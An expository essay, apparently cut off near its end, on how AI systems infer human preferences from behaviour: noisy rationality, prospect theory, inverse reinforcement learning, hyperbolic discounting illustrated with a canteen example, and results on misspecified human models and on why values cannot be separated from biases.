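# What AI systems learn about human psychology when they predict people's choices and preferences

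## What it means for an AI system to have a model of human psychology

Many AI systems predict what people will do or infer what they want. A recommender on a video site estimates which clip a user will watch next. Companies tune chat assistants using people's ratings of their answers, and researchers have trained networks to predict which of two gambles a person will take. A system that does this well has learned some regularities of human behaviour, so in a loose sense it has a model of human psychology. These models can vary in how much psychology they contain. A system can predict a purchase from past purchases without representing why the customer buys. It could also, at least in principle, represent something close to what a psychologist would write about her, including the mental shortcuts she uses and the size of the errors they cause.

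Suppose Alice passes the counter of an office canteen every day and takes a doughnut on four days out of five. She might like doughnuts, or she might prefer salad but give in when the doughnut is in front of her. Both descriptions fit her choices so far, but they lead to different predictions if the canteen starts taking orders a day ahead. She will order a doughnut if she likes them, but probably the salad if she only gives in at the counter.

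Alice is a simplified version of a simulated agent in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). That agent sets off for a vegetarian cafe but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. Real people show similar inconsistency. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) describes field experiments with home grocery deliveries, in which people's advance choices differed substantially from those they made on the spot. When people were allowed to bind themselves to their advance choice, about half did, and those with larger inconsistencies were, if anything, less likely to do so.

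Alice's *preference* is what she wants, written as a number for each outcome or action (researchers also call this her reward function). If salad is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6, she prefers salad. Her *policy* is what she does in each situation, such as choosing a doughnut at the counter and salad when she orders ahead. Her *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns her preferences into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) include all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias in the planner. If a system predicts Alice's behaviour perfectly, it has learned her policy, but not necessarily her preference or her planner.

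A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut that simplifies a decision. When Alice is in a hurry, she may take the first food that looks good, which saves time and usually does her no harm. A *bias* is a systematic, predictable departure from what would best serve her own preferences. Alice's shortcut produces a bias when the doughnuts are closer to the till than the salad is, because it steers her toward doughnuts even if she would be happier with salad. Bad luck and slips of the hand are not biases because they don't consistently push her choices in one direction.

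### Four grades of detail

The least detailed model of Alice is a *value label*, such as "likes sweet food" or "values honesty", which describes what she cares about but not how she decides. It indicates which options she tends to favor, but not how often she will take the doughnut or under what conditions she won't.

A model of *preferences plus random error* is one step up. It assigns a value to each option and allows for mistakes, so it can reproduce the four days in five. But because it treats the mistakes as random, it doesn't predict more of them at the counter than on an order form.

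A model with *named biases with measured strengths* also accounts for people's systematic errors, and the strength of a bias matters as much as its name. Suppose the pleasure of the doughnut (6) comes at once and the benefit of the salad (10) comes a day later. Evans and colleagues model impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k is how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1, Alice at the counter weighs 6 against 10/2 = 5 and takes the doughnut. A day earlier she weighs 6/2 = 3 against 10/3 = 3.3 and orders the salad. With k = 0.5 she would choose the salad at the counter too, and with any k above 2 she would order the doughnut even a day ahead. Predicting her choice therefore requires a value of k, not just the knowledge that she is impatient.

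The most detailed grade is a model of the decision process itself, the steps that lead to a choice. For example, *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between foods, and found that taste began to influence the movements after about 899 milliseconds and healthiness only after about 1,044. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* reviews related findings that people with less self-control give more weight to taste, and that health cues, a shift of attention or a change of mindset can move choices towards healthier food. Someone who knows that taste influences the choice before healthiness does can guess how a health rating on the doughnut tray would affect what people choose, even if nobody has tried it in this canteen.

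The table gives each grade's prediction for two changes to the canteen.

| Grade of detail | Alice orders the day before | A large health rating appears on the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Value label | Doughnut | Doughnut |
| Preferences plus random error | Doughnut four times in five, as before | Doughnut four times in five, as before |
| Named biases with measured strengths | Salad, if k lies in the right range | No change, unless someone has measured this effect as well |
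| Decision process | Salad, since a distant taste has less pull | More salad, since healthiness enters the decision sooner |

A more detailed model is not always better, because it needs more data and can be wrong in more ways. If the canteen never changes, the model with random error will predict Alice's lunches about as well as any other.

### Noisy rationality

Preferences plus random error have a standard mathematical form, which turns up in nearly every method for learning what people want. It goes by the name of noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

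P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The probability that a person picks an option is exp(β × value) for that option, divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Alice is choosing between a salad and a doughnut, and the salad is worth one unit more to her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so she picks the salad half the time. She picks it 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 percent of the time at β = 3, and the percentage approaches 100 as β grows.

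For any positive β, the formula gives the better option a probability of at least one half. If Alice eats a doughnut on four days out of five, the formula can therefore fit her choices only by giving the doughnut the higher value, by about 1.4 units at β = 1. Evans and colleagues warn about this inference, because an observer who allows only for noise may conclude that someone does not want an option when a systematic bias repeatedly keeps her from it.

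Researchers also cannot determine β from choices alone, because the predicted choices depend only on the product of β and the values. A gap of 1.4 units with β = 1 gives the same behaviour as a gap of 0.7 with β = 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers who want to estimate β need a calibration reward function, meaning some cases where they already know the values. The usual model for pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, avoids this problem by setting β to 1.

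*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the formula besides convenience, including that it is the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) given certain constraints from observed behaviour. The same paper argues that inferring preferences and values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) is more favourable to the formula. It reports that a noisy-rational model can approximate many systematic biases once β is learned from data, and that the serious harm comes from setting β too high. Both papers can be right, because a low β limits the damage by making a system infer less from a biased person's choices, but carries no information about the direction of the bias.

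*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this assumption as the standard model of human decision-making, and points out that a fixed β treats every deviation from rationality as uniform noise. An alternative is to model specific biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) does this by changing one part of a rational planner at a time. Changing the discount factor makes the simulated person short-sighted, and changing her beliefs about what her actions lead to makes her over-optimistic.

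### Expected value and prospect theory

Much of the research on human choice uses gambles rather than food, because a gamble's payoffs and probabilities are numbers. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 1 percent chance of $500. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Both options here have an expected value of $5, since 0.01 × $500 = $5. Someone who cares only about expected value is therefore indifferent between them, and a noisy-rational version of her chooses each option half the time at every β.

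Real people tend not to be indifferent. The best-known account of what they do is *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a revised version and estimated its parameters. The theory makes two changes to expected value. A gain of x dollars counts as x raised to the power 0.88, so each further dollar matters a little less. And people act on a decision weight w(p) in place of the probability p:

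w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains

The sure $5 has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1, and the $500 has a value of about 237. The weight for a 1 percent chance is about 0.055, more than five times the true probability, so the gamble is worth 0.055 × 237, or about 13. The theory therefore predicts that people take the gamble. Without the weighting, the curved values and the true probability would make the gamble worth only 2.4, and people would keep the $5.

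The same model predicts the opposite choice for losses. Tversky and Kahneman found that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains (loss aversion), and they fitted a slightly different weighting parameter for losses, 0.69. A sure loss of $5 then has a value of about −9, and a 1 percent chance of losing $500 has a value of about −21. The model therefore predicts that the person who bought the lottery ticket will also pay $5 for insurance.

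These parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley, who were each paid a flat $25 and did not play the gambles for money. Tversky and Kahneman caution that their weighting formula fits well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. A 1 percent chance lies outside that range, so the figure of 13 is more an illustration than a measurement. The data do support the direction of the effect, since the students' median cash value for a 1 percent chance of $200 was $10, five times its expected value.

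Prospect theory, like the named biases, summarizes people's choices without claiming that they calculate with its formula. It also gives each bias a strength, which a model imitating people can get wrong even when it gets the direction right. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had four language models stand in for participants in a forecasting experiment and measured how strongly each forecast reacted to new data. The models showed the same biases as people but at different strengths, a difference that checking only for the presence of each bias would have missed. In a stable environment, where a rational forecaster would not react at all (a score of 0), people scored 0.59 and the models between 0.15 and 0.40, so both overreacted, but the models did so less. In an unstable environment, where the rational score was 0.94, people scored 0.89 and the models between 0.26 and 0.71,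 so the models underreacted much more than people did.

### Predicting a choice and inferring a preference

The predictions described so far use what *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) calls a *forward model*, which predicts what a person will do from assumptions about her beliefs, goals and desires. An *inverse model* infers those beliefs, goals and desires from what she did. The best-known technical version is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how the person plans. A related inference is performed by a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to score how much they would approve of an answer.

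The two directions depend on each other. The usual inverse method starts with a forward model, often the noisy-rational one, and uses Bayes' rule to find which preferences would have made the observed choices likely. An error in the forward model therefore distorts the inferred preferences, sometimes without a drop in predictive accuracy that would reveal it. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

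### Showing a bias and predicting one

Researchers can test a language model in two ways. They can offer it a gamble and see what it picks, which shows whether its own choices have human biases. They can also ask it what a person would pick, which shows whether it can predict those biases in someone else. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, a model may predict a bias accurately without showing it in its own choices.

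People also show this gap when they predict each other's choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted how others would choose between gambles. The predictions were right about whether people would seek or avoid risk, but they were closer to risk-neutral than the choices people made for themselves.

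The evidence on models' own choices is mixed. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason at length before answering defaulted to maximizing expected gains, showed weak loss aversion and hardly distorted probabilities. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while in tasks about beliefs the large advanced models often answered rationally. A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), places models between human bias and economic rationality and reports that they are more susceptible to nudges than people are. These differences are probably due partly to the choice of tasks and models. None of these results establishes how well a model would predict a particular person's choices.

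A human-like bias in a model's choices does not show that a human-like process produces it. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. They added cues that make people think of a purchase as a treat, such as a small reward just earned, or as a chore, such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason. Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue, on average more than twice as often as after a chore cue. The theory of human choice they were testing says this happens because the treat frame makes people care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues could check this in ten of the models by varying price and quality slightly and measuring how the choices changed. Although the bias appeared nearly everywhere, only 26 percent of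 the pairings of a model with a cue showed both predicted changes, and 12 percent showed the opposite of both. The comparison with people depends on the theory being right about how people choose.

A language model's picture of people depends partly on how it was trained. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, most of it written by people. *Post-training*, often on human preferences, then turns it into an assistant. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that learning from human-written examples moves a model towards how people behave, while learning from raters' preferences moves it towards what people expect.

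### What to ask of such a system

To find out what an AI system has learned about people, one can start with how detailed its model is. Accuracy on familiar cases rarely shows this, since all four models of Alice are consistent with her choosing doughnuts for a month. The informative tests are cases where the models predict different choices, such as the order placed a day ahead or the 1 percent chance of $500.

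One test of a model of human psychology is whether it transfers to situations unlike those it learned from. Ho and Griffiths describe the history of decision research as a trade-off between accuracy and generality. The theory that people maximize expected utility applies to any new situation but is false. The many heuristics that psychologists have collected since the 1970s describe particular cases more accurately, but it is hard to know which one will dominate in a new case. A learned model could likewise apply broadly but be wrong, or fit the cases it learned from without showing what people will do in new ones.

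Another question is whether the model separates what people want from the mistakes they make. Sometimes it is unclear whether a choice was a mistake. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview by Davey (2018), Owain Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party with a friend instead. She may have given in to temptation, or she may value living for the moment, and her behaviour is the same in both cases.

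Finally, the model affects how the system can influence a person. A system whose model includes only that Alice likes doughnuts can offer her doughnuts, but one whose model includes her discount rate could remind her to order lunch the day before, or wait until she is standing at the counter to offer them. To distinguish these uses, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her towards situations where her actions serve those preferences very badly. Applying that test requires knowing her preferences and not only her habits.

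## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a program learns to maximise the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver only needs a reward that produces good driving, even if it differs from what the driver had in mind. Someone who wants to know what a person values needs a reward that matches those values, so mistakes about how that person decides matter much more.

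### A decision problem with the reward left out

An IRL problem starts from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a sequence of choices. For Alice's lunch, it would list the places she can be (states), the moves she can make in each place (actions), the chance that each move takes her to each other place, and a discount factor γ that shrinks a reward for every step she has to wait. A complete description would also include the reward for each state or action. An IRL problem instead includes a record of what Alice did and an assumption about her planner. An algorithm then looks for the reward that would have led such a planner to behave as she did.

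Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the planner is perfect. They characterize all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and then derive three algorithms for finding a reward. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition for optimality by comparing actions. If the reward depends only on where Alice is, her action a* in state s is optimal when

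Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other action a

Here P is the chance of reaching the next state s′, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward Alice can expect from s′ if she keeps to her policy. If she turns towards the salad bar, the places on that side must be worth at least as much to her as those on the other side.

Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since Alice then gains and loses nothing whatever she chooses. Researchers therefore add a second criterion. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists Ng and Russell's paper among the maximum-margin methods, which look for a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible.

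Assuming that people plan perfectly also rules out mistakes. If Alice takes the salad on four days and the doughnut on the fifth, in the same situation, both choices are optimal only if the two lunches have equal reward.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues introduced a more forgiving method, maximum-entropy IRL, in 2008. As Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe it, the method treats a person as maximizing reward while randomizing her actions as much as possible, which makes her noisily rational. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the version that Skalse and Abate analyse, her planner maximizes the expected value of

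Σ γ^t × (reward at step t + α × entropy of her next choice)

With α near zero she almost always takes the best action, and a larger α spreads her choices more evenly.

To fit the method to data, an algorithm starts with an estimate of the reward. It then calculates a value Q for each action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions available there, a soft version of the maximum. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q). The algorithm adjusts the reward to make the person's observed actions more likely, and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. The result is a single best-fitting reward. Bayesian IRL instead computes a probability for every candidate reward, but Hong and colleagues note that it works less well on large problems.

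### Alice between the salad and the doughnut

Neither planner has any systematic bias, and an example shows how this affects the inference. Alice again values a doughnut at 6 and a salad at 10 and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, but delay is now measured in steps, and the salad bar is one step beyond a doughnut shop. Three steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the salad 10/5 = 2, so she wants the salad. At the door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the salad 5, so she wants the doughnut, as she did at the canteen counter.

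The discount factor γ cannot produce this switch. It multiplies both values by the same amount for each step Alice takes, so she keeps preferring whichever lunch she preferred at the start.

Alice now has two routes. On one, the path forks three steps before the shop, and each branch leads to only one of the two lunches, so she commits at the fork. The other route runs past the shop's door, where she can go in or walk on. Alice also makes random errors, with β = 2 applied to her discounted values. She then picks the salad 73 percent of the time at the fork and 12 percent of the time at the door. Suppose a system observes exactly these proportions over 100 lunches on each route.

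If the system assumes noisy rationality but not the bias, it must explain all 200 lunches with a single difference in value between the doughnut and the salad. Alice ate salad at 85 of them, or 42.5 percent, so in the best fit the doughnut is worth 0.15 more than the salad. The system therefore gets her preference backwards, and it predicts poorly on both routes.

If the system assumes hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, it can solve two equations for the two values:

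salad/5 − doughnut/4 = 0.5

doughnut − salad/2 = 1

The solution is a salad worth 10 and a doughnut worth 6. The table adds what the system would infer with the wrong k.

| Assumed planner | Salad | Doughnut | Predicted salads per 100, fork | Predicted salads per 100, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 0.15 below the doughnut | Only the gap is known | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | 13.5 | 10 | 73 | 12 |
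| Hyperbolic, k = 1 (true) | 10 | 6 | 73 | 12 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 73 | 12 |

The three hyperbolic planners fit equally well, so the system cannot estimate k without seeing Alice choose at another distance. But all three imply that she prefers the salad. Any positive k gives this ranking, because the salad must be worth more for Alice to switch from it to the doughnut as she approaches.

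Modelling the bias helps here because the system saw Alice at the fork. Her choices at the door alone are as consistent with a salad worth 1 and a doughnut worth 1.5 as with a salad worth 10 and a doughnut worth 6. The system also assumes that the undiscounted values are what Alice really wants, and observing more of her lunches cannot confirm this.

### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

Evans and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of inference without knowing k in advance, or even whether the person is biased. Its simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two doughnut stores. Some are Naive and expect to keep ranking the options as they do now. The one Alice is based on is Naive, and gives in at a doughnut store on the short route to the cafe. Others are Sophisticated and foresee the temptation, so they take a longer route that avoids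 the store. When planning a future choice, a Naive person measures delays from today, while a Sophisticated person measures them from the moment of that choice, as she will when it comes.

People can also be ignorant. Someone who walks towards the noodle shop and then eats at the cafe may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The system therefore compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, amount of noise and type of planner, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each given the route. It infers from the Naive person's route that she either makes very large random errors or is Naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than the doughnut store, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnuts.

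In one test, the system was given three episodes in which someone chose the doughnut store twice and the cafe once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that did not account for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 human judges shown the same episodes, 54 percent, plus or minus 7 points, thought she preferred the cafe, which is consistent with an even split.

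Two other experiments suggest that people explain behaviour by temptation mainly when they already know what someone likes. In one, 120 judges first saw two episodes in which the person went to the cafe, then rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the other, 71 judges without this background wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The system ranked these explanations similarly. Agreement with human judges is a weak standard because the judges can be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to it.

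This system reaches the grade of named biases with measured strengths, but only for the biases that its designers thought to include.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. A rational Alice takes the salad on both routes whether it is worth 7 to her or 70. The biased Alice's switch at the door is more informative, because with k = 1 she switches only if the salad is worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much to her as the doughnut.

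Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality*, found this effect for a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. They simulated the people because nobody can independently check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. Their basic test used 20 random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They gave the system the person's exact bias and up to 30 of the person's steps. They scored it by log loss, which is lower when the system assigns the true reward function a higher probability. With enough data, every bias except a form of loss aversion had at least one strength at which the system scored better than it did with a rational person.

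A driving simulation from the same work helps explain the result. The driver has one of four reward functions and has to merge into traffic. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges in much the same way under all four, and the log loss for inferring her reward function is 1.383, almost the same as for guessing among the four (1.386). If she plans only three steps ahead, she goes off the road to overtake when she cares enough about speed, and merges normally otherwise. The log loss then falls to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four reward functions down to two. Random errors can also be informative, because a person who makes them chooses the better option more often when its advantage is larger, whereas a perfectly rational person always chooses it.

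These gains depend on a correct model of the bias. When the system treated biased people as noisily rational, with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The system infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. In many cases, though, the system still gained from modelling the right type of bias at the wrong strength, as in the rows of the table with k = 0.5 and k = 2. Part of the damage may come from fixing β at 10, which assumes that people make few errors, since too high a β was also the main source of harm in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

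### How much error the inference can tolerate

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model's error grows. Hong and colleagues measure this error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. They show that for any assumed model and any set of observations in a problem with continuous actions, there could be a person whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

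In Hong and colleagues' example, if the person has one particular reward, she is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to take almost exactly the action that the system happened to observe. This quirk covers such a tiny range of actions that it barely affects the divergence, but it completely changes what the observation implies about her reward. They consider such a case unlikely in practice.

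They also prove a more encouraging result, that the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the divergence, where c measures how strongly a condition called log-concavity holds. Roughly, the condition means that if raising the value of salad has made Alice less likely to choose a doughnut, raising it further must not make her more likely to choose one again. Most of the biases they simulated seemed to satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

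In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues had ten participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gradually shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As the assumed model came closer to the human players, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved. This supports the encouraging theorem, but the unknown reward was a single number (the position of the pad), so there were fewer ways to get it wrong than there are with a person's preferences in general.

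Skalse and Abate study which errors do no harm when the system has unlimited data. A wrong β is one, because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the system only needs to identify the best policy, it can safely assume noisy rationality for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. That excludes Alice at the doughnut shop's door, because she usually takes the lunch that is worth less to her. If the system assumes perfect planning, no error is harmless. None of the three standard planners (perfect, noisily rational and maximum-entropy) guarantees the right answer if the system is wrong about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to.

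The problem with the discount factor arises because rewards at different times can cancel out. Suppose Alice receives a bonus of 950 when she reaches the shop's door and a penalty of 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. With γ = 0.95, the penalty counts as 950 on arrival and cancels the bonus, so she behaves the same with or without the pair. With γ = 0.96, the penalty counts as 960, so she loses 10 by passing the door, which is more than the difference between a salad and a doughnut. A system that has γ slightly wrong can therefore infer large bonuses and penalties that Alice does not have, or miss ones that she does. If the bonuses and penalties were larger, an even smaller error in γ would matter.

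Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how much a wrong model of behavior can distort the rewards inferred from it. On their scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. This matters in practice because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who report that a false assumption about which options the person was choosing between can be catastrophic in some cases.

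They also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring errors in the reward by the ordinary distance between the numbers that define two rewards. Multiplying all of Alice's values by 100 produces a reward that is far from the original by this measure but ranks her options identically. A reward whose values are all very small is close to its exact opposite, even though the two rank everything in reverse order.

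The two groups reach different conclusions largely because they allow for different rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorems apply when a person might want almost anything, including large payments that cancel out. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown. The system that watched Alice was similarly restricted to rewards in which only the two lunches had any value, so a wrong k did not reverse the preference it inferred. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. This seems to me more a trade than a solution, because the restriction is itself a guess about what people want. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

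### People who are still learning

Most of these methods also assume that a person's policy stays the same while the system observes them. But someone who has just started watching films from a new country may try several genres before discovering she likes the thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a system can infer about such a person from her actions alone.

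They first assume only that she has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where she faces the same options each time, the system can find her favourite by predicting that she prefers whatever she chose last. Its total loss is then at most slightly larger than hers. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other options, because she can learn to pick the best film without her choices revealing how much worse the others are.

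If a person is noisily rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth, the system can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant, from how often she chooses each one. This extends guarantees for preference inference to people whose behaviour changes, though the work consists of proofs and has no experiments with people. The designer still has to know what kind of learner the person is.

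### Learning the bias from data

A designer could have the system learn a planner instead of choosing one by hand. The system could learn it from demonstrations or, if it is a language model that infers preferences from choices, from text. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with demonstrations in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Behaviour alone cannot determine both a planner and a reward, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

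For their planner, Shah and colleagues used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed while they inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In a second method, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The behavior came from 12 kinds of simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who over- or underestimated risks, each with and without random errors. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this plan collected.

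| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 86.4% |
| Network trained to imitate noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Network trained to imitate perfect planning | 67.0% |

Learning the planner therefore helped when all the methods used the same kind of network, but the network planned imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm reached 98.1 percent, while a planner that had been learned from known rewards reached 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

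The detailed results support that conclusion mainly for people who make no random errors. For a naive hyperbolic discounter, the exact algorithm reached 96.1 percent even though it ignored the person's bias, compared with 91.1 percent for the learned planner. But when an otherwise optimal person made random errors, the exact algorithm fell to 8.7 percent. Its average over all 12 kinds of people was 71.9 percent, lower than that of both learned planners. Better networks would presumably reduce the loss of precision, but the experiment doesn't show how much precision would still be lost with real people, whose biases may also change from task to task.

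Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything and specifying every bias. Hong and colleagues describe studies by Reddy and colleagues that already take this approach. In these studies, the system learns only a person's mistaken beliefs about how her actions affect the world, which makes the inferred reward more accurate.

Shah and colleagues needed their assumptions to infer rewards accurately. When they trained the planner and rewards together without first making the planner near optimal, plans based on the inferred rewards collected only 2.6 percent of the maximum on average. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, the version trained this way predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other method they tested. The exact algorithm, which had recovered that demonstrator's reward almost perfectly, predicted only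 25.7 percent, partly because several moves were often equally good.

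## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from biases

More data might not have helped Shah and colleagues' system recover people's rewards without extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine her reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder versions of this problem. Choices do not reveal the scale of Alice's values, for example, but a system can help her without knowing it. Economists who estimate preferences from choices face a less harmless version, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the identification problem. If a person is noisily rational, how often she picks action a rather than a′ reveals the difference in their total values:

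log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. Since Q includes the rewards she expects later, she may choose an action because she likes it or because she believes it will lead to something she likes. To resolve this ambiguity, economists either assume that her beliefs match the true probabilities and infer her rewards, or treat her rewards as known (a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise) and infer her beliefs.

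The problem is worse for people who discount as Alice does. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally cannot be used to infer enough about such a person's reward to identify the best policy for them. Alice's two routes to lunch were an easy case because only two values were unknown.

All these results assume that the system knows roughly how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when it does not.

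### Any reward fits any behaviour

They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward, which together yield her policy π = p(R). They assume that the system already knows π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help. Leaving out her random errors, Alice's policy is still to choose a doughnut at the counter and a salad a day ahead.

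Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Alice's behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that could not produce her policy under any reward.

The same gap appears if the system uses Bayes' rule. To judge how well a reward explains a policy, it has to calculate

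P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

An AI system cannot separate a person's values from their biases by observing behaviour until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner (a way of turning values into choices) before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are does not imply how they ought to be without an extra premise.

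They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which reproduce any policy without giving a believable account of the person. The table shows these pairs for Alice, along with the pair from the earlier example and its reversal.

| Planner | Reward | What a system serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter | Salad 10, doughnut 6 | Help her order ahead |
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
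| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Leave her choices as they are |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Give her a salad at the counter and a doughnut when she orders ahead |
| Reversed hyperbolic discounter: plans for the opposite of its reward | Salad −10, doughnut −6 | Keep her away from the salad |

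All five pairs predict the same choices. In the greedy pair, Alice's weakness at the counter counts as a preference for doughnuts at counters, so she never makes a mistake, while in the anti-greedy pair everything she does is a mistake.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann expected their first theorem to surprise nobody, since it assumes nothing about the planner. Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem. They measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

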